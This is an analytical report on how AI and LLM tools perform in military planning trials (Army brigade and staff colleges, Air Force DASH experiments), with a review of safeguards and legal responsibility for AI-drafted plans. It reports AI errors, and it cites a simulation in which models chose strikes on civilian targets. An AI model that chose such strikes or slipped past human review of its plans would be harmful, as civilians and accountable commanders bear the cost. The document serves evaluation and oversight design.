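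The tool had few opportunities to misread the planners, because it received twenty minutes of explanation instead of one line and they had already decided what "cover the north bridge" meant. The reviewers could also compare the draft with what they had said an hour before. For the same reasons, the exercise is a poor test of whether a model can understand a commander's purpose. The officers deliberately kept AI away from the intent, the choice of the decisive operation and the acceptance of risk.

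### What the staffs had to fix

Even under these favourable conditions, the brigade's tools made serious mistakes. The section chiefs found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement), and plausible names for control measures that weren't in the original order. Some travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. In the invented bridge order, the tanks follow the infantry by ten minutes, so an error of that size could leave the infantry alone on the far bank for an hour.

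Most of these look like execution errors, because the correct information was available and the tool wrote something else. They fit badly with the officers' claim that the machine "preserved and formalized command thought". The errors in travel time are less surprising, since Wilcox and Metcalf report that an earlier War College experiment found LLMs unreliable at calculation and reasoning about geography.

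The three officers credit the section chiefs' training and discipline for catching the mistakes. This is plausible, but they give no count of the mistakes, and a record of those the staff caught can't show how many it missed. They also don't say whether the section chiefs fixed the text themselves or told the tool to do it.

That detail would have been useful, because the brigade also had AI carry each refinement of the plan through the timelines, task lists and matrices. Keeping these consistent normally takes a staff a great deal of effort. It is also the kind of repeated editing in which models damaged documents in the DELEGATE-52 experiment. If the inverted phase lines appeared in the first draft, a careful initial review would be enough, but if they appeared during a later update, the staff would have to recheck everything after each change.

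The brigade's best idea for finding such problems was to use AI to generate questions. The executive officer prompted a tool for difficult ones and took them to a staff meeting to coordinate the plan. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A staff that asked a similar question about the bridge order would probably notice that the artillery annex still had the old crossing time.

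*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a mission analysis trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College that produced an omission. Fourteen students analysed a mission with little AI support, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform to do the same work. The first agent read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, constraints and risks. The second analysed the enemy, and the third combined the results. The fourth turned the results into a briefing without access to the original documents.

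The finished briefing lacked risk assessments, among other things. The writers attribute the omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions, but the first agent already had the job of identifying risks. The risks may therefore have been lost between the first agent and the slides, and the last agent couldn't consult the order to find them. The commander's guidance passed through the same agents, so if an early one misread it, the last one had nothing to check it against.

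The trial's scores are hard to interpret. The writers reported that the AI briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the students' version, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. Full marks meant an exact match with the students' work, so the AI's mission statements lost points for being different, even though the writers thought they were better. The writers don't say who did the rating.

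The saving in time is more convincing. The two-student team took two hours. The article says the human staff took about five, although the stages it lists add up to five and a half. If all fourteen students on the human staff worked throughout, they put in 77 hours of labour against the pair's four, a much larger saving than the three hours the article reports. But the fourteen also gained a detailed understanding of the problem, and a staff needs some people with that understanding to judge the next plan.

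Another group at the college corrected its AI by arguing with it. The group had no intelligence officer, so for an exercise it asked Anthropic's Claude to work out which of five plans the enemy was following. The students uploaded the scenario documents and told Claude to cite them and to stop and ask if anything was missing or contradictory (Noll and McConnell, *Designing AI Integration*, 2026). They then gave it forty news items one at a time. About every ten turns, Claude updated a spreadsheet of its findings, which the students debated.

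The students and Claude disagreed mainly over bridging equipment that the enemy had moved towards one of its possible routes. The students thought this was a stronger sign of a major attack there than Claude did. They could have told Claude to change the weighting, but they chose to let it keep its own as a dissenting view. Claude's final report listed the equipment as evidence for that route but rated an attack elsewhere about twice as likely.

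This is a sensible way to treat a judgment that nobody can yet check, and it avoids pushing the model to agree. Noll and McConnell don't reveal which plan the enemy was following, so readers can't tell whether the students or Claude had judged the equipment better. They also don't report how often Claude stopped to ask a question. Noll belonged to the group, and the article reads more like a recommendation of the group's method than a test of it.

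### Who can tell that the output is wrong

Reviewers sometimes object to output that is consistent with everything they gave the machine. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how this happened when the staff college used an AI agent to decide the outcome of each turn in a wargame. The prompts for the first course of action described every friendly action in detail. The agent's results consistently favoured the friendly side, and the staff often had to step in. For the second course of action, one agent received the same kind of detailed prompt and another received only the main effort and key tasks. The agent given less detail produced results that seemed far more realistic.

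The paper concludes that a well-informed AI needs little more than the commander's intent for each turn. This is weak support for Nichols, who wants officers to command AI agents through intent, because the agent was refereeing rather than planning. A long list of friendly actions may well bias a referee towards the friendly side, but it would give a planner more information about what the commander wants. The staff also judged realism mostly by instinct.

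On the third turn, that instinct misled them. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent decided that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent, which the staff found far too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, it pointed to the artillery and aircraft that the plan made fully available. The officers had been assuming, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. They changed the assumptions and ran the turn again:

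| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The results moved in the right direction when the inputs changed. This supports the agent's logic but does not prove it sound, despite the paper's claim, because nobody compared the results with a real battle or an established combat model. Asking for the reasoning was clearly the right response. If the staff had typed "make the losses more realistic" instead, the agent might well have done so, and the officers would never have discovered their own assumption.

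Officers seem most inclined to use a model on unfamiliar subjects, where they find it harder to challenge. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to an LLM tool in four planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), an artillery officer says he was much keener to use it when the exercise put him in another job, such as logistics or information planning. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and felt little need for it.

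Using a model outside one's specialty makes sense for learning the basics but is risky for reviewing a plan. An artilleryman filling in as a logistics planner can get a useful introduction from a model, but he probably won't spot a fuel estimate that is half what it should be.

The students used the tool most in mission analysis, when they were still collecting ideas, and less in the later steps. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence improved the answers, though people who got poor answers may have given up. Their evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage data, so it shows when students used the tool and how they felt about it, not whether their plans improved. Chapa and Cantu don't describe what students had to correct.

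They also found that students often turned to one another instead of the model, and they recommend fixed points in the process at which a team must consult it. Asking a colleague can help avoid misreading the commander's intent, though, because someone who was in the room may remember why the commander wanted the north road kept clear.

### Speed and subtle errors in the Air Force trials

The Air Force has run the most systematic trials, a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for a small part of battle management, such as choosing a weapon for a target. Military crews then work through simulated combat with and without the tools. During DASH-2, developers often sat beside the crews and changed their software in response to complaints. Most corrections were therefore made by changing the code between runs,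 which is rather different from an officer typing a correction to a finished plan.

In DASH-1, an Air Force experiment in spring 2025, AI tools made decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The same staff did one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

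DASH-2 followed in July 2025 and produced two quite different accounts. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that led the trial, told reporters that AI had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took sixteen minutes to produce three. But he said the AI's plans weren't all viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that a subtle error like this takes more expertise to catch than an absurd one.

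The official press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was published days before the general spoke and was much more enthusiastic. In it, Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that hosts the trials, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true, because the human crews also made mistakes. The general was also quick to excuse the tools, since two weeks left no time to build in proper checks.

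At the same error rate, a tool that generates more options gives the reviewer more work. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Henley reports that a single fix would have raised this to over 90 percent. If a tool produced 300 options, about 90 would be invalid at the lower rate, and as many as 30 could still be invalid after the fix.

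Nobody can read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so their order matters. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent. But he gave no figure for how often the top option was the one the commander would have picked, so it is unclear how well the rankings matched that intent.

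DASH-2 is better documented than most of these trials because a DefenseScoop reporter watched part of it. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force needed to organise its data better. He also said that the crews' feedback had taught the vendors to "speak the language". An officer using a commercial chatbot can also explain his vocabulary to it, but he can't have the developer change the software overnight.

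### A viable plan can still be the wrong one

The AI tools did best in DASH-3, in September 2025. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan longer sequences of action, such as moving aircraft to other bases or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, while the AI tools took less than a minute.

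In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons not to read too much into the results. The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people tended to forget under pressure but the best tools retained. The company behind the 97 percent figure had also prepared its data with unusual care, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its tool could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations.

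The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the human crews as a whole. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published the other tools' scores, without which a reader can't judge what a typical tool can do. Weather was also less of a test for the tools, because the simulation couldn't fully include it and organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. DASH-3 may therefore have offered few chances to repeat the mistake with the infrared weapon.

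The crews produced a sound plan only 48 percent of the time on these problems, which casts doubt on the usual remedy of having a person check the machine's plan. It is often easier to recognise a good plan than to write one, but an airman who knows little about jamming may struggle to do either. Henley quotes a lieutenant who regarded some of the AI's output as "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, but that requires a reviewer who can tell which parts still need work.

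Most importantly, a plan can be viable and tactically valid without doing what the commander wants. In the bridge example, artillery that is available and in range could destroy the bridge and drive off the defenders. This plan would pass a test of whether it could work, but it would leave the division stuck on the wrong side of the river. The DASH-3 briefing material included the commander's intent, so the judges may have considered it, but the Air Force hasn't explained publicly how they decided that a plan was valid. The 97 percent figure therefore can't be taken to measure fidelity to intent.

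It isn't a measure of LLMs either, because the tools in the first three trials were probably not all LLMs. Ohlund spoke of LLMs as one source of hallucination risk, and said his team had seen no hallucinations in DASH-3. The Air Force later described the tools as a mix of "artificial intelligence and automation" services. A conventional program that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons won't invent a phase line, but it can't interpret "I can't lose the tanks" unless someone has turned that into a rule.

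In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next matched weapons to that action, and a third built a complete course of action around the match. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain said his team had needed up to an hour for a single task the week before and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. The Air Force was still analysing its data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

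A chain like this could pass on a misreading in the same way as the staff college's agents. If the first tool marks a radar for destruction when the commander wanted it jammed, the second will choose a suitable missile and the third will arrange the refuelling. The crews had the job of testing the tools' decision logic, but the Air Force hasn't reported what they found.

The next DASH trial, in July 2026, came closer to testing whether a plan keeps up with changing guidance. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during play. A tool then has to apply the new rule along with the old ones that still hold. The release contains no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how well any of the tools did.

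### Thunderforge's 36 percent

Scale AI credits Thunderforge, the planning project it is working on for the Pentagon, with a 36 percent cut in planning time. The figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a company e-book that promises results from the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a figure of its own. The advertisement gives no baseline and doesn't make clear whether planning took 36 percent less time or staff worked 36 percent faster. A ten-day planning job would take 6.4 days in the first case and about 7.4 days in the second.

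Scale AI is more candid in its policy paper *Agentic Warfare*. *Agentic Warfare* says that AI wargaming has produced "too little comparative evidence" and recommends that every major wargame using AI compare staffs with and without the tools. Scale AI would benefit from more of these trials, but the recommendation is a good one, and a result from such a trial would be much stronger evidence than the 36 percent.

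The paper suggests measuring speed, the quality of courses of action, risk identification and staff performance under pressure, but it doesn't list fidelity to the commander's intent separately.

### The missing case of a misread plan

No public report appears to document an LLM-drafted plan that went wrong, in an exercise or a real operation, because the model misread the commander's intent. The War College plan comes closest, but its known fault was that it did not account for the team's resources. The brigade's inverted phase lines look like errors made while writing up a plan the officers had already settled.

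US forces have also used AI in war. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes software built next to Transportation Command's staff during the war with Iran. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the same campaign, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). Neither these reports nor the Army's announcement about COA-GPT at Project Convergence gives a misreading rate for plans.

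The lack of a public case is weak evidence that misreadings are rare. Real plans are usually classified, and a staff that catches a misreading will normally fix it without writing a report. If nobody catches it, recognising it later requires a record of what the commander meant at the time, and few of these trials kept one.

The brigade in Louisiana nearly had the necessary record. It had a transcript of the planners explaining what they wanted, a first draft written from that transcript, and a final order checked by the staff. An observer could mark every difference between the draft and the final order, then ask the plans officer whether the tool had misunderstood him, made a slip, or got it right before he changed his mind. Comparing the final order with the transcript would also reveal some of the errors the section chiefs missed. The work would take one person a few days. The next brigade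 to try the method could save all three documents.

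## Safeguards and responsibility: what doctrine, law and practitioners propose

The brigade in Louisiana caught its AI tool's mistakes because the section chiefs read the draft closely, soon after they had heard the plan explained. A tired staff can't be relied on to do the same. Several safeguards could make mistakes less likely or easier to see, and most are adapted from things armies or programmers already do. The table rates six of them against the four ways a plan can go wrong. The ratings and times are rough judgments, since most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

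| Safeguard | Misreading | Execution error | Omission | Drift | Likely cost to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbrief by the model | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | A minute or two per correction |
| Intent in fixed fields | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Up to an hour, once |
| Marked comparison of drafts | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong | A few minutes per draft |
| Automatic checks | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Days to set up, then seconds |
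| Second reader | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Minutes for a model, up to an hour for an officer |
| Human planning first | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | From twenty minutes to several hours |

### A backbrief before the model plans

Before drafting or revising a plan, the model writes out, in its own words, its interpretation of what the officer wants, what it will change and what it will leave alone. Given the instruction "cover the north bridge", it might reply that an infantry company will dig in at both ends and that the artillery won't fire on the bridge. An officer who wanted only a few scouts there would spot the misreading in seconds, without reading a new plan.

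The best evidence for this is indirect. Liu and colleagues' mediator recovered over half of the lost performance by restating the conversation as one request, even though no user checked the restatement. But the company commanders in the battalion experiment often missed their superior's intent even though they had all briefed their plans back. Asking the model what it would do if the enemy's reserves arrived early would probably reveal more than a restatement.

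A model can also restate the intent correctly in its backbrief and then write a plan that contradicts it, because nothing forces the two texts to agree. One WARBENCH plan, for example, included a commitment to protect a maternity hospital, but then called for snipers to shoot fuel cans beside it.

None of the planning experiments measures how often this happens, but two results suggest where to expect it. AM-Bench's agents nearly always followed the constraints in their instructions, so models may rarely break a plain prohibition they have been given. In MA-Bench, models restated the higher headquarters' intent much better than they worked out its consequences. The greater danger is probably a plan that breaks no stated rule but does not do what the purpose requires.

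A staff could measure the problem itself:

contradiction rate = plans that break an approved backbrief ÷ approved backbriefs

Suppose a commander reads 100 backbriefs, sends back 20 and approves 80, and 8 of the 80 resulting plans (10 percent) violate what he approved. The backbriefs caught 20 misreadings in about a minute each, but the commander still has to read the plans. He may read them less carefully because he has just seen that the model understood him.

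### Intent in fixed fields

Instead of a paragraph, the commander fills in a short form, which the software sends to the model with every correction. For the bridge it might contain:

- Purpose: get the division across before the enemy's reserves arrive.
- Priorities, in order: keep the bridge intact, finish the crossing by noon, preserve the tanks.
- Prohibitions: no artillery fire within 500 metres of the bridge, and no traffic except ambulances on the north road.
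- Left to the planner: how to hold the far bank.

The ranking settles questions that an ordinary intent statement leaves open. For example, COA-GPT's scoring rule could give the same score to a plan that destroyed more enemy units and a plan that lost fewer friendly ones. If the commander has already ranked preserving the force above destroying the enemy, the second plan is better.

It clearly matters to write prohibitions down, since AM-Bench's agents almost never respected constraints that the researchers had left unstated. But this supports stating constraints in any way, and a plain sentence might work as well as a field on a form. Resending the form each time should also help prevent drift, since the guidance doesn't get buried in the middle of a long conversation.

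Strict rankings can mislead, though. If an intact bridge always outranks a crossing by noon, the model should accept a three-hour delay for the slightest gain in the bridge's safety, which no commander intends. A limit is better, such as "delay the crossing by up to thirty minutes to protect the bridge". Each limit takes thought. Spending an hour on five or six such lines seems worthwhile, but a commander who tries to cover everything will end up with something like the tens of thousands of pages that Lacey imagines.

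### A marked comparison with earlier drafts

The most direct defence against plan drift is software that highlights every difference between two drafts, as a word processor tracks changes. If a revision moves the fuel convoys onto the ambulance road, the officer sees a mark in a section he hadn't asked the model to change. Marks would also help a reviewer find the kind of damage that research agents did to their own reports in Chen, Li and colleagues' experiment. That experiment didn't give human reviewers marked changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

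Comparing the two versions of a plan doesn't reveal text that should have changed but didn't. If the infantry crossing is delayed by half an hour and the artillery annex keeps its old times, the comparison leaves the annex unmarked. A tool that also highlights passages linked to the change, as LEDGER does, would catch some of these omissions.

The software also needs to compare each draft with the last version the commander approved, because small changes add up. If a boundary between two battalions moves 200 metres in the same direction in each of five revisions, each change looks like rounding, but the boundary ends up a kilometre from where the commander approved it. If the model rephrases every paragraph, the software highlights the whole order and the officer stops checking the changes. A list of changed times, places and unit tasks would be quicker to read.

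### Automatic checks of hard constraints

A program can find some mistakes without any judgment, by checking the plan against fixed rules. The company that marches 30 kilometres in two hours would have to move at 15 kilometres an hour, so a program with a limit of 5 kilometres an hour would reject the plan. Other rules could require that every key task has a unit assigned to it, that no convoy uses the north road, and that no target lies too close to the bridge.

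RevGuard's results are encouraging, since none of the faults its researchers planted got past its rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives a reason to apply such rules to targets. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act as countries in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall's score for how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

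These models are now old, and the rise may only mean that the simulated conflicts got worse, so it isn't good evidence of drift. But a program that compares each target with a list of protected sites would flag such strikes regardless of why the model chose them.

The checks can only enforce the rules they are given. A plan to blow up the bridge passes all of them if nobody wrote down that the bridge must survive. The hospital plan might pass too, because its snipers aim at fuel cans and the hospital isn't on the target list. The plan must also be in a form the software can read. If the staff uses another model to extract times and routes from a prose order, that model can make mistakes too.

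### Review by a second model or officer

Suppose an officer misses one serious error in five. If a second reader also misses one in five, and the two readers' misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of serious errors get past both. If both miss the same errors, the share stays at 20 percent. A second reader, human or machine, therefore helps most when they tend to miss different errors from the first.

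A second model given the same vague correction may misread it the same way. Models are also poor at judging whether a document is sound overall, as GPT-5.4's ratings in the DELEGATE-52 study showed. Asking specific questions, like the yes-or-no items in MA-Bench, should work better.

A second model could also read only the finished plan and infer the commander's intent from it. If the inferred intent is "destroy the enemy on the far bank" and the commander wanted an intact bridge, the plan is wrong, even if the first model's backbrief was perfect. This check would take a minute and is meant to catch plans that don't match a correct backbrief, but it needs testing.

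A second officer brings knowledge that a model lacks, though officers have shared blind spots too. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) warns that people who trust AI output because it fits their experience may reinforce their biases. Two officers from the same branch could both approve a plan because it looks familiar. The section chiefs in Louisiana had the advantage of covering different specialties.

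### Human planning before anyone consults the model

If the commander and a few officers work out the plan first, they can give the model a full explanation instead of one line, and they have something of their own to compare with the model's draft. This should reduce misreading and anchoring. It won't prevent slips in the writing, since the Louisiana brigade's draft had inverted phase lines even though officers had made the plan by hand.

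In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) proposes building the habit through simulation-supported planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. That seems sensible, given that the War College team asked its AI for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. But neither that wargame nor the experiments on reviewers tested such pauses.

This safeguard takes the most time, and it gives up much, though not necessarily all, of the time that the AI was supposed to save. The brigade in Louisiana planned by hand and still finished each order in about 23 hours. Even twenty minutes with a map and a pencil would let the commander form his own view before seeing the model's plan.

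### Whether the greater danger is planning too slowly

Every safeguard takes time, and a late plan can also lose a battle. Drinkall, who is worried about these systems, gives a fair summary of the case for speed. American doctrine draws heavily on the strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately tends to win. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence, argued that AI could make commanders' decisions both faster and better.

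This argument is strongest for the units below the headquarters. Each hour a brigade spends polishing its order leaves its battalions an hour less for their own plans and rehearsals, so a decent order issued early may be more useful than an excellent one issued hours later.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that headquarters now lack "the willingness to say no" more than they lack time. He is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where his team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks for campaign planning. His article is a rare first-hand account of LLMs in a working headquarters rather than an exercise.

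In his view, a model readily produces balanced, complete and defensible plans, and this balance hides that nobody has decided what matters most. Suppose the bridge commander asks for the tanks to be safe, the north bridge held and the far bank secured. The model adds a paragraph for each. The plan reads well, but there are only enough troops for two of the three, and nothing in the order shows which one the commander would give up. The commander hasn't made that choice, so the model hasn't misread anything. More rounds of correction may make this worse, since the model will add whatever anyone asks for.

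Denzel proposes that staffs use the model to generate several competing versions and show the commander where each one fails. His team did this with US Forces Japan's mission. Every version the models wrote failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one of the command's roles at the expense of another. The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

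That was probably a good decision, but it is an awkward example for an essay on imposing priorities, because the commander declined to rank the three roles. Denzel says this kept the priorities within each role clear. He also concedes that staffs wrote balanced plans to avoid hard choices long before AI, and he has no comparison to show that they do it more now. His warning still exposes a weakness in the fixed-field form, which works only if the commander does the ranking. If the staff let the model suggest the priorities, they automate the step that Denzel wants people to take.

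Richard Farnell, an Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, is more worried about what the rest of the staff understands. People can draw incompatible conclusions from the same screen, and faster analysis then helps them act on those conclusions sooner. In his invented example, an adversary closes the waters around an island chain for three days. A staff that immediately asks an AI for the best course of action gets an answer before anyone has agreed how much risk of escalation is acceptable. The answer may also reflect one service's assumptions, such as the Navy's, without the others noticing.

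Farnell offers no experimental evidence, but the problem he describes could easily arise when one officer corrects a plan in a private chat. After six rounds of corrections, that officer would be the only person who knows why the artillery's position in the plan changed. Circulating the corrections and backbriefs with the draft would take almost no effort.

Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that a record of right answers is a reason to trust software that identifies tanks, because somebody can go and check. Planning software can't build such a record, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed by luck. He would therefore judge the whole arrangement of people and machines by how well it fits its environment, meaning whether it presents the situation intelligibly, offers plausible explanations, and improves with feedback. Pfaff also draws on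 Boyd's idea that the winner is the side that revises its picture of the world faster, which may not be the side that decides faster.

Pfaff is right about whether a plan will work, but it is much easier to check whether the plan is what the commander asked for, because the commander can answer that before the operation begins. A staff can record how often a model's drafts match what the commander wrote down beforehand. Pfaff's test of plausibility is also hard to reconcile with Denzel's experience, in which plausible plans were the only thing the models produced easily.

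The advocates of speed and their critics may disagree less than it seems. Denzel wants commanders to spend the time that AI saves on choosing between priorities, and he says faster drafting should make them slow down. The risk is that higher headquarters will shorten the deadline once drafts arrive sooner, and the backbrief and the second reader would then be the easiest things to cut.

### Who answers for a plan that misread the intent

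US Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility, so they answer for what their units do, including a staff officer's careless correction and the plan a model makes from it. Criminal liability is separate and generally depends on what the commander knew or should have known.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes the compatible position that legal duties fall on people, who can't pass them to software, and that AI decision-support tools should support human judgment about the use of force without replacing it. An officer who approves an AI-drafted bombardment therefore has the same duty to consider civilians on the far bank as one who planned it by hand. The Committee has also warned about automation bias and about working at a pace that leaves no time to question the output.

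The Pentagon's best-known rules on human judgment barely apply to planning tools. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and an LLM that drafts an order for an officer to read isn't obviously a weapon system. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the original.

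The original directive did mention commander's intent in its definition of an unintended engagement, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It would cover a strike that harmed too many civilians, but not a plan that caused no excessive harm and left the division on the wrong side of the river.

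On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system to include software that runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, which could cover some planning tools, depending on the wording. Agreement won't be easy, since Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

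The memorandum does little to settle who is responsible for a bad plan. A summary in Small Wars Journal describes commanders at every level as "personally accountable", but for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. The memorandum also requires security and reliability tests, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. If Pfaff is right, reliability tests will be least informative for planning.

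The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, also aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Someone could support fielding AI quickly and still want staffs to take their time over each plan. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that cut testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force.

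On 10 June the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" while urging the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Committee approval does not make the bill law.

For planning, what counts as human judgment matters more than who is responsible. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were discussing targets, but a commander who has ten minutes to approve a forty-page order is in much the same position, since he is fully responsible for the order but has hardly read it.

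A rule for planning tools could require the commander's intent in writing before the first draft, a saved copy of every draft and correction, and the name of whoever approved each version. If the plan failed, an investigator could use these records to tell whether the commander's words were unclear, the staff officer typed the wrong instruction, or the model misread a correct one, so the army would know which problem to fix. The commander would still be responsible in all three cases.
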